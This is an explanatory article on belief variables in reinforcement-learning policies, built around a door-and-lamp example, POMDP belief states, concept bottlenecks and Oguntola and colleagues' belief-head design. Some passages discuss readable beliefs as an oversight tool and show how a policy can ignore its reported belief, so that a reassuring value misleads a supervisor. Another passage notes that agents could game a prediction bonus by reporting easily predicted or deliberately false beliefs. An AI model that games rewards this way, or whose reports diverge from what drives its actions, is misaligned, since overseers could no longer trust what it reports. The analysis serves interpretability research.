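# Named beliefs inside reinforcement-learning policies: how they are built and what they show

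## What is a belief in a reinforcement-learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from reward how to act in an environment. The agent receives observations, chooses actions and gets rewards, which are numbers that score how well it is doing. Training adjusts the agent to raise that score. The function that turns its observations into actions is called its policy. The policy is now usually a neural network, so thousands or millions of unlabeled numbers lie between the observation and the action.

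Some researchers reserve a unit inside the agent's network for one named fact, such as "the door is locked". They train the unit to match the actual state of the door, and the rest of the network uses its value when choosing an action. Such a unit is called a belief variable, and if the training works, reading it should show what the agent takes to be true. How far this holds depends on what "belief" means. Researchers use the word in at least three senses, the oldest of which has an exact mathematical definition.

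### How reward trains a policy

Advantage actor-critic, the training method that Nguyen, Daley and colleagues (2020), in *Belief-Grounded Networks for Accelerated Robot Learning under Partial Observability*, use for their robots, is a fairly standard recipe. It has two parts. The actor is the policy, and it gives each available action a probability. The critic estimates the return, meaning the total reward still to come, with later rewards counting for a little less. After the agent has acted, the training procedure compares the return $R$ with the critic's estimate $V$ and adjusts the actor to reduce

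$$-\log \pi(a \mid s)\,\bigl(R - V(s)\bigr),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in state $s$. If the return beat the estimate, the adjustment makes that action more probable in that state. If the return fell short, the action becomes less probable. The critic learns from the same comparison. No term in the formula refers to doors or locks, so a network that learns this way will represent the state of a lock only in so far as doing so pays, or by accident.

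The formula also assumes that the policy receives the state of the environment, $s$, as its input, but often it does not. Partial observability means that the agent's observations do not determine the state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot in an office building whose movements sometimes fail and whose sensors sometimes confuse a corridor with a corner. The robot might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance that it is on the fifth. *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) uses the example of a frog jumping between lily pads in fog. An agent that reacts only to its latest observation will do the same thing in every place that looks the same, even if those places require different actions.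 It has to remember what it has seen and done, and use that to estimate what it cannot see.

### A door and a lamp

For example, an agent might face a door that is locked half the time. It can't see the lock, but it can see a lamp, which is lit with probability 0.8 if the door is locked and 0.3 if it is unlocked. The agent can try the door, for a reward of +10 if it is unlocked and −10 if it is locked, or take a detour, for a reward of +2 either way.

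Suppose the lamp is lit. Bayes' rule weighs each possibility by how well it predicts the lamp:

$$\Pr(\text{locked} \mid \text{lit}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.73.$$

The same calculation for an unlit lamp gives 0.10/0.45, or about 0.22. If $p$ is the probability that the door is locked, trying the door gives an average reward of $10(1-p) - 10p = 10 - 20p$, which exceeds the detour's reward of 2 only when $p$ is below 0.4.

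| What the agent sees | Probability of locked | Average pay for trying the door | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lamp | 0.50 | 0 | Detour |
| Lamp lit | 0.73 | −4.5 | Detour |
| Lamp unlit | 0.22 | +5.6 | Try the door |

An agent that makes the best use of the lamp earns 3.6 on average, compared with 2 for one that ignores the lamp and 6 for one that can see the lock. Trying the door when the lamp is unlit is the right choice, even though the door is locked 22% of the time in that case and the agent then loses 10.

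Changing the payoffs can change what the agent should do without changing the probability. If the detour gave a reward of −5 instead of 2, the threshold would rise from 0.4 to 0.75. The agent should then try the door even with the lamp lit, because the probability would still be 0.73, which is below the new threshold.

### The belief state

The belief state is the probability distribution over environment states, given everything the agent has observed and done. For the door it comes down to one number. For the robot it is one number for each place where the robot might be. The agent does not have to go back over its whole history at each step, because it can compute the new belief state $b'$ from the old one $b$, its last action $a$ and the new observation $o$:

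$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\,\sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}.$$

$T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ moves the environment from state $s$ to state $s'$, so the sum uses the old probabilities to predict how likely $s'$ is after the action. $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to $s'$, and multiplying by it gives more weight to states that made the observation likely. Dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

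In the door example, looking at the lamp does not change the lock, so the belief update depends only on $O$. A four-cell corridor example from Kaelbling and colleagues also uses $T$. The goal is the third cell, and the agent starts in one of the other three, each equally likely. When the agent tries to step east, it moves east with probability 0.9 and west otherwise, and walls stop it at the ends. After one step east without observing the goal, the probabilities for cells one, two and four are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second step east, again without observing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent now has a fair idea of where it is, though it has observed only the goal's absence.

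A policy that receives only the belief state can do as well as any policy that keeps the complete record. This result dates from the control theory of the 1960s. Papers usually cite Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) for it, as *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) does. Monahan's history credits Charlotte Striebel with the proof for a wide class of problems, and says that Åström and Masanao Aoki formulated the problem at about the same time.

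*Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) briefly argues that the belief state is all an agent needs from its history to choose the best plan. By definition, once the present state is fixed, the past has no further effect on the future. The past can therefore improve a prediction only by providing information about the present state, and the belief state already contains all of that information. Two histories that lead to the same belief state give the same odds for all future rewards under any plan, so the same plan is best after both.

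If the lamp flickers, each look can be a fresh draw with the same probabilities. An agent that sees it lit and then unlit arrives at the same probability that the door is locked, 0.43, as an agent that sees it unlit and then lit, so they lose nothing by forgetting the order. If they must act now, both should take the detour, even though the door is more likely unlocked than locked. An agent therefore has to take its own uncertainty into account, which is why Kaelbling and colleagues do not define the belief state as the single most probable state.

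The guarantee holds only if $T$ and $O$ are correct. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that an agent that plans over belief states seems to earn reward merely for believing it is in a good state. This is harmless only because the belief comes from a correct model. An agent that has to learn how its environment works starts without such a model, so Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, regard the belief state as unavailable to it. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of the situation described here.) *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) still takes the belief as the natural basis for control when the dynamics are unknown, but distinguishes the belief under a candidate model from the belief under the true one.

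The other obstacle is computation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, calls exact computation of the belief state and the best policy "wildly intractable". The theorem is also about the best possible policy, which training may not find. In three simulated tasks where a robot finger had to locate objects by touch, Nguyen and colleagues found that a policy given the true belief state did significantly worse than one that used its history with some extra guidance.

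Learning agents therefore usually carry some other summary of the past, which they update from its previous value, the last action and the new observation. Sinha and Mahajan call this summary an agent state. They show that an agent can act optimally using only the agent state if, for each action, it is enough to predict the expected immediate reward and its own next value. The belief state meets both conditions, but a window of the last few observations in general does not.

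An agent's summary of its observations can count as a belief without looking like a probability. In a problem from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it and one with a prize. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, opening the prize door gives +10, and listening gives −1. When the agent listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Starting from even odds, the best long-run policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other, then open the opposite door. A controller can follow this policy by tracking only the difference between the two counts. If listening is only 65% accurate, the required difference grows to five. When the agent opens a door in the 85% version, the belief state gives a probability of 0.97 that the tiger is behind the other door, but the controller stores only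 a count of two.

### Three meanings of "belief"

The belief state is the correct posterior, the probability that follows from the evidence by Bayes' rule, and it serves as a standard to compare the agent against. With the lamp lit, it is 0.73, whether or not anything inside the agent has that value.

People who build belief variables use "belief" differently, to mean the number that a trained variable outputs. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) uses the word this way. Its example is a two-valued variable for whether a door is locked, whose value a network learns to predict. The output can be false in the everyday sense, such as "unlocked" when the door is locked. It can also be badly calibrated, such as 0.95 where the evidence supports 0.73, but a posterior of 0.73 is not false if the door turns out to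 be open.

There is also the internal quantity that the policy actually acts on, meaning the one that would change the action if it were different. For the door, this could be just "lit" or "unlit". A policy that takes the detour when the lamp is lit and tries the door when it is not earns the full 3.6 without representing any probability.

Nguyen and colleagues' network contains all three as separate objects. During training, the simulator supplies the true posterior, and an extra output of the network learns to reconstruct it through a penalty on the difference. The network computes both this reconstruction and the action from an earlier layer of features, so overwriting the reconstructed belief while the robot was running would not change its movements. On four classic test problems, the policy did about as well as one that received the true belief state, and in the finger tasks it was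 the only method to reach perfect success.

When these three coincide is the central question about named beliefs. A report can match the posterior while the policy goes by something else, which is the danger that Oguntola and colleagues single out: the network may learn to ignore its beliefs. A policy can also act sensibly while the variable beside it reports nonsense. (Whether any of the three deserves the word "belief" in a philosopher's sense is a further matter.)

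### What a readable belief is for

The idea of computing a decision from named quantities comes from image classification. A concept bottleneck is a network in which one stage, $g$, predicts concepts that people have named in advance, and another, $f$, computes the answer from those predictions alone, so its output for an input $x$ is $f(g(x))$. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that grade arthritis in knee x-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes. On the x-rays they were about as accurate as ordinary networks; on the birds the best of them got 20% wrong, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Because the answer depends only on the predicted concepts, a person can change one and see how the answer changes. In a simulated test, replacing two predicted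 x-ray concepts with their true values cut the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. But when training gave the concepts too little weight, putting in the true values made the grades slightly worse.

Belief variables apply this design to policies, which output an action instead of a grade. The most immediate use would be diagnosis. Suppose the agent tries a locked door and loses 10. The reward is −10 whatever the cause, but the lamp and the variable together help identify what went wrong. If the lamp was unlit and the variable was 0.22, the loss was bad luck. If the lamp was lit and the variable was 0.1, the fault is in the part of the network that estimates whether the door is locked. If the variable was 0.9 and the agent tried the door anyway, either the choice of action is at fault or the policy does not use the variable.

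Koh and colleagues tested the use of named variables to correct a model. Someone who finds the door locked could set the variable to 1 and expect the agent to take the detour. As Koh and colleagues point out, this changes the model's prediction, not the thing predicted, so setting the variable to 0 will not unlock the door. Oguntola and colleagues likewise hope that reasoning about beliefs will help to find and correct false ones, and make it easier for people and agents to work together.

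Readable beliefs might also help with oversight. A supervisor could watch the variable while the agent runs and step in when it departs from what the supervisor knows, before the agent acts on the error. Or an auditor could check an agent's beliefs separately from its decisions, as *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* proposes. The supervisor's approach depends heavily on the link between the variable and the agent's actions. If the policy responds to the lamp and doesn't use the variable, a reassuring value of 0.73 doesn't show what the agent will do at the door.

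## How is a named belief built into a policy?

Whether a policy uses its named beliefs depends partly on how its network is wired and which training signals reach each part. Oguntola and colleagues published a design simple enough to trace from observation to action. Their 2023 workshop paper is about theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. They wanted to reward agents for predicting one another's beliefs, so they first needed agents whose beliefs they could read.

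Three networks make up the policy. The belief head turns the observation $\mathbf{x}$ into a vector $\mathbf{b}$ of belief variables, such as the probability that the door is locked. The residual network turns the same observation into a vector $\mathbf{z}$, the residual, whose entries are unnamed. The action network receives both vectors, joined end to end, and gives each action a probability.

### Training the belief head

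The simulator stores the state of the door, so it can supply the ground truth $\mathbf{b}'$ as a label at every step. Training then reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the head's output is from the label:

$$L_{belief} = \begin{cases} \text{MSE}(\mathbf{b}, \mathbf{b}') & \text{for continuous facts} \\ \text{CE}(\mathbf{b}, \mathbf{b}') & \text{for discrete facts.} \end{cases}$$

MSE is the mean squared error. If the head predicts a wall at 3 meters and the wall is at 5, the squared error is 4. CE is the cross-entropy, which for a yes-or-no fact is the negative logarithm of the probability the head gave to the true answer.

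In the door-and-lamp example from the previous section, a half-trained head might output 0.60 for "locked" when the lamp is lit. The loss is then $-\ln 0.60 \approx 0.51$ if the door is locked in this episode and $-\ln 0.40 \approx 0.92$ if it is unlocked. A head of this kind usually computes a score $s$ and converts it to a probability with the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, so 0.60 corresponds to a score of about 0.41. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is the output minus the label, which is $0.60 - 1 = -0.40$ when the door is locked. A training step half the size of the slope raises the score by 0.20 and the output to 0.65. If the door were unlocked, the slope would be 0.60 and the step would lower the output to 0.53. Over many episodes, the output should settle near the posteriors, 0.73 with the lamp lit and 0.22 with it unlit.

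This calculation doesn't use reward. The head gets the same correction whether the agent walks into the door or takes the detour, and it gets a correction even in episodes where the agent never finds out whether the door was locked.

### What the named beliefs leave out

A single belief about the lock was enough for the original door problem, but it isn't enough if the detour is sometimes flooded. Suppose the detour is flooded half the time, regardless of the lock and the lamp, and that taking it then gives a reward of −10 instead of +2. The agent can see the water, but its only belief variable is about the lock.

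An action network that receives only that variable cannot distinguish a dry detour from a flooded one. When the lamp is lit, the average reward is now −4 for the detour and −4.5 for the door, so the network does best by always taking the detour. Its average reward across all episodes is then 0.3. An agent that also uses its observation of the water averages 1.8, because it takes the detour when it is dry and tries the door when the detour is flooded.

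The designer could solve this problem by adding a belief variable called "flooded", but this approach requires the designer to have thought of everything that matters. The alternative is the residual, a channel through which the policy can use facts that nobody named.

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues had already compared the two options in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They trained teams of robots to play a game of tag in which one team defends a location and the other tries to reach it. The policy had to predict facts such as whether an opponent is within tagging range, which opponent to pursue and which strategy the attackers are following. A "hard" version of the policy received extra variables for the opponents' positions and orientations, while a "soft" version had a residual in place of those variables. The researchers conjectured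 that a larger residual makes a policy less interpretable, because the policy can then rely less on the named variables, but they left a full analysis for later work.

### From two vectors to one action

In a real policy the action network has several layers. For the door, one line is enough. Let $b$ be the probability that the door is locked, and let $z$ be 1 if the detour is flooded and 0 if it is dry. Trying the door still pays $10 - 20b$ on average and the detour now pays $2 - 12z$, so the advantage of the door is

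$$(10 - 20b) - (2 - 12z) = 8 - 20b + 12z.$$

If the action network computes this score and passes it through the logistic function, it gives these probabilities of trying the door:

| Lamp | Detour | $b$ | $z$ | Score | Probability of trying the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit | Dry | 0.73 | 0 | −6.5 | 0.001 |
| Lit | Flooded | 0.73 | 1 | 5.5 | 0.996 |
| Unlit | Dry | 0.22 | 0 | 3.6 | 0.97 |
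| Unlit | Flooded | 0.22 | 1 | 15.6 | above 0.999 |

This is the behavior the designer hoped for, and the belief variable has a weight of −20 in producing it. But the residual network receives the lamp too. Suppose the residual has a second component, $z_2$, which is 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 when it isn't. Then the score

$$3.6 - 10.1\,z_2 + 12z$$

gives the same four probabilities, up to rounding, with a weight of zero on $b$. The two policies earn the same reward and have equally accurate belief variables. Nothing an observer could see in their outputs would tell them apart, and in the second one the belief variable is decoration. Joining the vectors makes the beliefs available to the action network without forcing it to use them.

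### Whitening

The obvious remedy is to stop the residual from repeating the beliefs. Zabounidis and colleagues did this by whitening, which is a linear transformation of all the belief and residual units together. Let $\mathbf{X}$ hold the values of those units over a batch of examples, one row per example, and let $\mu$ be their averages. Whitening replaces $\mathbf{X}$ with

$$\mathbf{X}' = \mathbf{D}\,\Lambda^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{D}^{\top}(\mathbf{X} - \mu),$$

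where $\mathbf{D}$ and $\Lambda$ hold the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the units' covariance matrix (the formula treats each example as a column). Afterwards every unit has a variance of one and no two units have any correlation. The idea comes from concept whitening, a technique for image classifiers that lines up the axes of an internal layer with concepts that people have named.

Correlation measures only linear relationships, though. A residual unit could be 0 whenever the lamp is unlit, and +1 or −1 with equal probability whenever it is lit. Its average would be 0 in both cases, so its correlation with the belief variable would be zero, but an action network could still recover whether the lamp is lit by squaring the unit's value.

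Oguntola and colleagues object that whitening also separates the named concepts from one another. If two doors in a building are on the same lock, for example, accurate beliefs about them have to change together, and a layer that removes their correlation cannot report both correctly. In practice, Zabounidis and colleagues whitened only partially, stopping the numerical procedure after a few steps, because going further tended to make training unstable.

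### The mutual-information penalty

Oguntola and colleagues therefore penalize dependence of any kind between the belief vector and the residual, and leave each vector free internally. Their measure is mutual information:

$$I(B;Z) = \mathbb{E}_{p(\mathbf{b},\mathbf{z})}\left[\log \frac{p(\mathbf{b},\mathbf{z})}{p(\mathbf{b})\,p(\mathbf{z})}\right].$$

The fraction compares how often a belief and a residual occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. The average of its logarithm is zero only if the two vectors are independent, so this measure would detect the squared-residual trick above.

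Calculating it requires the probability distributions themselves, and during training there are only samples: pairs of $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{z}$ from the latest batch of experience. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, give a way to bound it from above. (The name stands for contrastive log-ratio upper bound.) With the letters of the present problem, the bound is

$$I_{CLUB} = \mathbb{E}_{p(\mathbf{b},\mathbf{z})}[\log p(\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{b})] - \mathbb{E}_{p(\mathbf{b})}\mathbb{E}_{p(\mathbf{z})}[\log p(\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{b})].$$

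In the first term, the belief and the residual come from the same moment, while in the second the pairs are shuffled so that they come from different moments. If the belief helps to predict the residual, real pairs score higher than shuffled ones. Otherwise, shuffling makes no difference and the bound is zero.

For instance, suppose the residual is a noisy copy of the lamp that is right 90% of the time. The average log-probability is −0.33 for real pairs and −1.20 for shuffled pairs, since a residual from another episode matches the lamp only about half the time. The bound is the difference, 0.87, while the true mutual information is 0.36 (in units of the natural logarithm). If the residual carries only the flood, which is unrelated to the lamp, the bound and the mutual information are both zero. So the penalty discourages the residual from copying the lamp but not from carrying the flood.

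The proof that the bound never falls below the true value is short. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$I_{CLUB} - I = \mathbb{E}_{p(\mathbf{z})}\bigl[\log p(\mathbf{z}) - \mathbb{E}_{p(\mathbf{b})}[\log p(\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{b})]\bigr].$$

Here $p(\mathbf{z})$ is the average of $p(\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{b})$ over all beliefs. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so the difference cannot be negative. An upper bound is useful as a penalty because if training pushes it down to 0.05, the mutual information is at most 0.05. A lower bound of 0.05 would not limit how large the mutual information could be.

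One ingredient is still missing, because nobody knows $p(\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{b})$ for a neural network in the middle of training. A separate network, $q_\theta$, has to learn to predict the residual from the beliefs. If $\ell_\theta$ is the log-probability that this network gives to a residual after seeing a belief vector, Oguntola and colleagues' two losses are

$$L_q(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\ell_\theta], \qquad L_{residual}(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\ell_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}[\ell_\theta],$$

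with averages over real and shuffled pairs. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights of the predicting network and $\sigma$ for those of the policy. Reducing $L_q$ makes $q_\theta$ better at guessing the residual. Reducing $L_{residual}$ changes the residual so that the guesses get worse. Each batch of experience updates both, since every change to the residual puts the predictor slightly out of date. The agent doesn't need the predictor once training is over.

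When the predictor is learned, the guarantee becomes conditional. If $q_\theta$ gave the same prediction whatever the belief was, real and shuffled pairs would score equally, and the penalty would be zero even for a residual that copied the belief perfectly. Cheng and colleagues prove that the formula is still an upper bound as long as $q_\theta$ describes the real pairs better than the shuffled ones. If that condition fails but $q_\theta$ is within a small error of the true conditional distribution, the result is off by less than that error. In their simulations with 20-dimensional vectors, where they could calculate the true value, their estimates had the lowest bias of the methods they compared. A residual inside a policy is harder to predict because it keeps changing as the policy learns.

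The penalty can also remove useful information. If a caretaker tends to lock the door in wet weather, floods and locked doors are correlated. A residual that encodes the flood then also contains information about the lock, so the penalty discourages it from encoding the flood, even though no belief variable covers floods. How well the penalty works in trained policies has to be measured by experiment and can't be derived from the formulas.

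### The combined loss, with two corrections

The agents learn from reward by proximal policy optimization, or PPO, a widely used relative of the actor-critic method described earlier. It uses the same comparison between the return and the critic's estimate, now called the advantage, $A_t$. It also limits how much one batch of experience can change the policy. Let $r_t$ be the probability that the updated policy gives to the action taken at time $t$, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. The PPO objective is

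$$L_{PPO}(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_t\bigl[\min\bigl(r_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\bigr)\bigr],$$

where "clip" means that a ratio outside the two limits counts as the nearest limit. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action that had a probability of 0.50 and turned out well gains from being raised to 0.60, and no further. An action that turned out badly gains from being lowered to 0.40.

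The complete loss for the policy is then

$$L_{policy} = -\alpha L_{PPO} + \beta L_{belief} + \gamma L_{residual},$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are positive weights that the designer chooses, and training makes the total as small as possible.

Both formulas differ from the published ones. Oguntola and colleagues print $1+\epsilon$ for both limits of the clip. Taken literally, the agent would learn from good actions as usual but learn almost nothing from bad ones, because the objective would be flat for a bad action unless its probability had already risen by more than 20%. They also print a plus sign in front of $\alpha L_{PPO}$, although PPO's objective should be maximized and the other two terms are losses to minimize. Minimizing the printed sum would train the agent to do badly at its task, while maximizing it would train false beliefs and a residual that copies them. These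 are presumably misprints and not errors in the code, since the agents did learn to play. The earlier paper by Zabounidis and colleagues has the correct sign, since it maximizes the reward objective minus the concept loss.

### Why reward must not reach the belief head

Training a neural network involves working backwards from the loss, layer by layer, to calculate how each weight should change to reduce it. These calculated changes are called gradients. Because the action depends on $\mathbf{b}$, gradients from the reward part of the loss would flow back through the action network and into the belief head unless they were blocked.

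In the door example, when the lamp is unlit and the detour is dry, the head outputs a probability of $b = 0.22$ that the door is locked, and the agent tries the door with probability 0.97. Trying the door is the better choice in this situation, so the agent would earn more if it always did so. Lowering $b$ to 0 would raise the probability of trying the door to 0.9997 and add about 0.1 to the average reward. The reward gradient would therefore push $b$ toward "certainly unlocked", even though the door is locked 22% of the time in this situation. The variable would then reflect both how likely the door is to be locked and what the agent ought to do about it.

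Oguntola and colleagues block these gradients, so only the belief loss changes the belief head. The action network can still become more decisive by enlarging its own weights, without distorting the reported beliefs. Presumably the gradient from the mutual-information penalty must also stop before it reaches the belief head, since the head could otherwise reduce the penalty by making its beliefs less informative.

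Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, takes the other route. Grupen's dissertation introduces concept bottleneck policies, with concepts such as the orientation of a teammate. One joint loss trains the whole policy:

$$L_{CBP} = L_{RL} + \lambda L_C.$$

$L_{RL}$ is the loss from reward, $L_C$ is the loss on the concepts, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concept loss counts relative to the reward loss. A small $\lambda$ lets a concept drift from its label when that increases reward, while a large $\lambda$ favors accurate concepts but may reduce reward. Blocking the gradients removes this tradeoff, so in the design of Oguntola and colleagues the weight $\beta$ mainly affects how fast the head learns.

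A drawback of the belief loss is that it penalizes errors of the same size equally wherever they occur, even though the dry detour decision depends only on whether $b$ is above or below 0.4. A head with limited capacity may use that capacity on distinctions that don't affect any decision. Reward still influences the head indirectly, because it shapes where the agent goes and therefore which examples the head learns from.

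Oguntola and colleagues claim that blocked gradients and the penalty together ensure that any information about the named facts reaches the policy only through the head's attempt to infer their true values. This seems too strong, because the penalty compares the residual with the head's output, not with the lock. A head that has learned nothing might output 0.5 in every episode. A constant output shares no information with the residual, so the residual can carry a perfect copy of the lamp while the penalty stays at zero. A similar problem arises whenever the observation contains a clue that the head has failed to use.

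### Beliefs about another agent's beliefs

The paper's main idea is the second-order belief, which is one agent's prediction of what another agent believes. Suppose the door is locked, but agent A believes it is unlocked. Agent B should then believe that the door is locked and predict that A believes it is unlocked. (The paper uses this example but swaps B's belief and prediction, so that B believes the door is unlocked and predicts that A thinks it is locked.) B's prediction is correct if it matches A's belief, even though A's belief is false.

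Each agent computes its prediction for agent $i$ by starting from its own belief and adding a correction:

$$\mathbf{B}_i = \mathbf{b} + f(\mathbf{x})_i,$$

where $f$ is another neural network. If B's own probability for "locked" is 0.95 and the correction for A is −0.80, B predicts that A's probability is 0.15. The agents then receive a bonus, in practice a deduction, that depends on how good these predictions are:

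$$r = r_{task} + \lambda\, r_{tom}, \qquad r_{tom} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{CE}(\mathbf{B}_i, \mathbf{b}^{(i)}).$$

$K$ is the number of agents, $\mathbf{b}^{(i)}$ is the output of agent $i$'s belief head, and $\lambda$ is a weight (unrelated to Grupen's). For continuous beliefs, squared error replaces cross-entropy. If A outputs 0.10 and B predicts 0.15, the cross-entropy is 0.34. It would be 2.70 if B assumed that A shared B's belief.

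Oguntola and colleagues made the prediction error part of the reward, rather than one more loss, because reward also affects where an agent chooses to be. An agent rewarded for accurate predictions over a whole episode has a reason to go where it can watch the others, or to act so that their beliefs become easier to predict. For example, B might stand where it can see whether A has noticed the lamp.

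The formula has a side effect that the paper doesn't discuss. If beliefs enter it as probabilities, even a perfect prediction is penalized, and the penalty grows with the other agent's uncertainty. It is 0.69 when A is at 0.5, but only 0.06 when A is at 0.01. The bonus is therefore larger when the other agents are certain, whether or not they are right. The published losses also contain no term that trains $f$ directly. Reward changes how likely actions are, and a prediction is not an action, so it is unclear how the corrections improve.

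This bonus is another reason to keep reward from training the belief heads. If reward could change them, two teammates might learn to collect the bonus by reporting "unlocked" for every door, because that report is very easy to predict. Oguntola and colleagues mention a hostile version of this problem, in which an agent deliberately produces false beliefs. When the reward gradients are blocked, an agent can affect its belief head's output only through what it does and sees. Computing the bonus requires access to every agent's beliefs during training. After training, each agent acts on its own observations, so it can play with agents of a different design or with people.

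### A game of deception

The paper tests the design in one environment, a variant of a simulated task called physical deception. Two good agents and an adversary move around a flat world with two landmarks, one of which is the target. Nobody tells the agents which one. The good agents share a reward that is higher the closer the nearest of them is to the target and the farther away the adversary is. The adversary loses reward for its distance from the target. It gets a bonus if it reaches the target and a penalty if it reaches the other landmark, and both shrink as time passes. (The published formula has the bonus and the penalty the wrong way round.)

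The good agents observe a randomly weighted sum of their distances to the target. The adversary can only watch how they move, so if both good agents head straight for the target, they reveal it. Every agent has belief variables for which landmark is the target and for the random weights, and the simulator supplies the labels for both. Training alternated between the two sides, with one side fixed while the other learned for 100,000 steps.

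Oguntola and colleagues trained four combinations, each with five random seeds, meaning five separate runs from different random starting points. They report the average reward per episode, with what they call the variance in parentheses:

| Beliefs | Good agents' reward | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.889 (±0.23) | −15.32 (±0.51) |
| First-order, all agents | 2.209 (±0.11) | −15.17 (±0.29) |
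| First-order for all, second-order for good agents | 2.760 (±0.44) | −17.78 (±0.32) |
| First-order for all, second-order for the adversary | 1.636 (±0.41) | −14.01 (±0.30) |

Whichever side received the second-order bonus did better, and its opponents did worse. The largest change was in the adversary's reward, which fell by 2.6 when the good agents learned to predict beliefs. This drop is far larger than the spread between runs would explain.

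The evidence that first-order beliefs help by themselves is much weaker. The good agents gained 0.32. If the figures in parentheses are variances across the five seeds, the standard error of that difference is about 0.26, and the gain could easily be chance. If they are standard deviations, as the ± sign would normally suggest, the standard error is about 0.11 and the gain looks more solid. The paper reports no statistical test, and its figures come from the best hyperparameter setting. Both sides also received beliefs at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect on either side. The agents with beliefs had labels during training that the others never saw, and those labels could have improved learning without the policy using its beliefs.

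The agents' behavior fits this reading. Without beliefs, each good agent drifted toward a different landmark while the adversary wandered, apparently at random. They behaved similarly with first-order beliefs. Good agents with the second-order bonus sometimes swapped landmarks during an episode, and an adversary with the bonus moved quickly to one landmark. Swapping might well confuse an observer trying to guess the target, but the paper describes each strategy only briefly.

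Oguntola and colleagues report reward, but not the results that matter more to someone who wants to read an agent's beliefs. They do not report how often the belief variables were right about the target, what the residual carried after training, or any test in which someone overwrote a belief to see if the agent would go elsewhere. The published numbers are therefore compatible with a policy that uses its beliefs and with one that ignores them. They call the results preliminary and list a fuller comparison with whitening and with plain bottlenecks as future work. Carnegie Mellon University's *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026) dates Oguntola's later dissertation, *Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, to 2025. Its stated focus is using psychological ideas about inferring mental states to make multi-agent reinforcement learning interpretable.

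## What does a belief variable learn to say when it is trained on the true state?

The label for a belief variable is always 1 or 0, but the head in the previous section should learn to output about 0.73 when the lamp is lit. A short derivation shows why for both losses that Oguntola and colleagues use.

Take all the episodes in which the head receives the same input, and let $p$ be the fraction of them in which the door is locked. If the head outputs $b$ for that input, its average cross-entropy and the slope of that average are

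$$C(b) = -p\ln b - (1-p)\ln(1-b), \qquad C'(b) = \frac{b-p}{b(1-b)}.$$

The slope is negative when $b$ is below $p$ and positive when $b$ is above it, so the loss is smallest at $b = p$. The average squared error is

$$S(b) = p(1-b)^2 + (1-p)b^2 = (b-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is also smallest at $b = p$. Since $p$ is the probability that the door is locked given the head's input, the ideal output is a posterior. In the lamp example it is 0.73 with the lamp lit and 0.22 with it unlit. The leftover term $p(1-p)$, about 0.20 with the lamp lit, is loss that no amount of training can remove, because the lamp doesn't settle the matter.

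Statisticians call a loss with this property proper. Some reasonable-looking losses, such as absolute error, are not proper. The average absolute error is $p(1-b) + (1-p)b$, a straight line in $b$, so a head that minimized it would output 1 for a lit lamp and 0 for an unlit one.

*Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (Humplik, Galashov and colleagues, 2019) explains why a belief variable can learn a probability from labels that contain only the truth. Each training episode draws the hidden state and the observations together, so among episodes with the same observations, the hidden states are a random sample from the posterior. The simulator supplies that sample without extra computation, even when nobody could calculate the posterior.

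The derivation describes the best possible output, which a real head may not reach. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) states that the network must be able to represent the true posterior. Suppose a head multiplies the lamp reading (1 or 0) by a weight and passes the result through the logistic function, with no constant term. It can learn 0.73 for a lit lamp but always outputs 0.5 for an unlit one, whatever the weight. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) warns against the common belief that a proper loss fixes such cases by itself. The guarantee for cross-entropy also requires enough data, and *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) describes small data sets as far from that point.

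### A head without memory

The posterior is conditional on the head's input, which may contain less than the agent has seen. The head in Oguntola and colleagues' formulas takes the present observation. If the agent passes the lamp and turns a corner to reach the door, the lamp is no longer in such a head's input, and its output should return to 0.5. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) defines a belief state computed from a limited window of recent observations and actions. If the window has length zero, this belief state is the prior.

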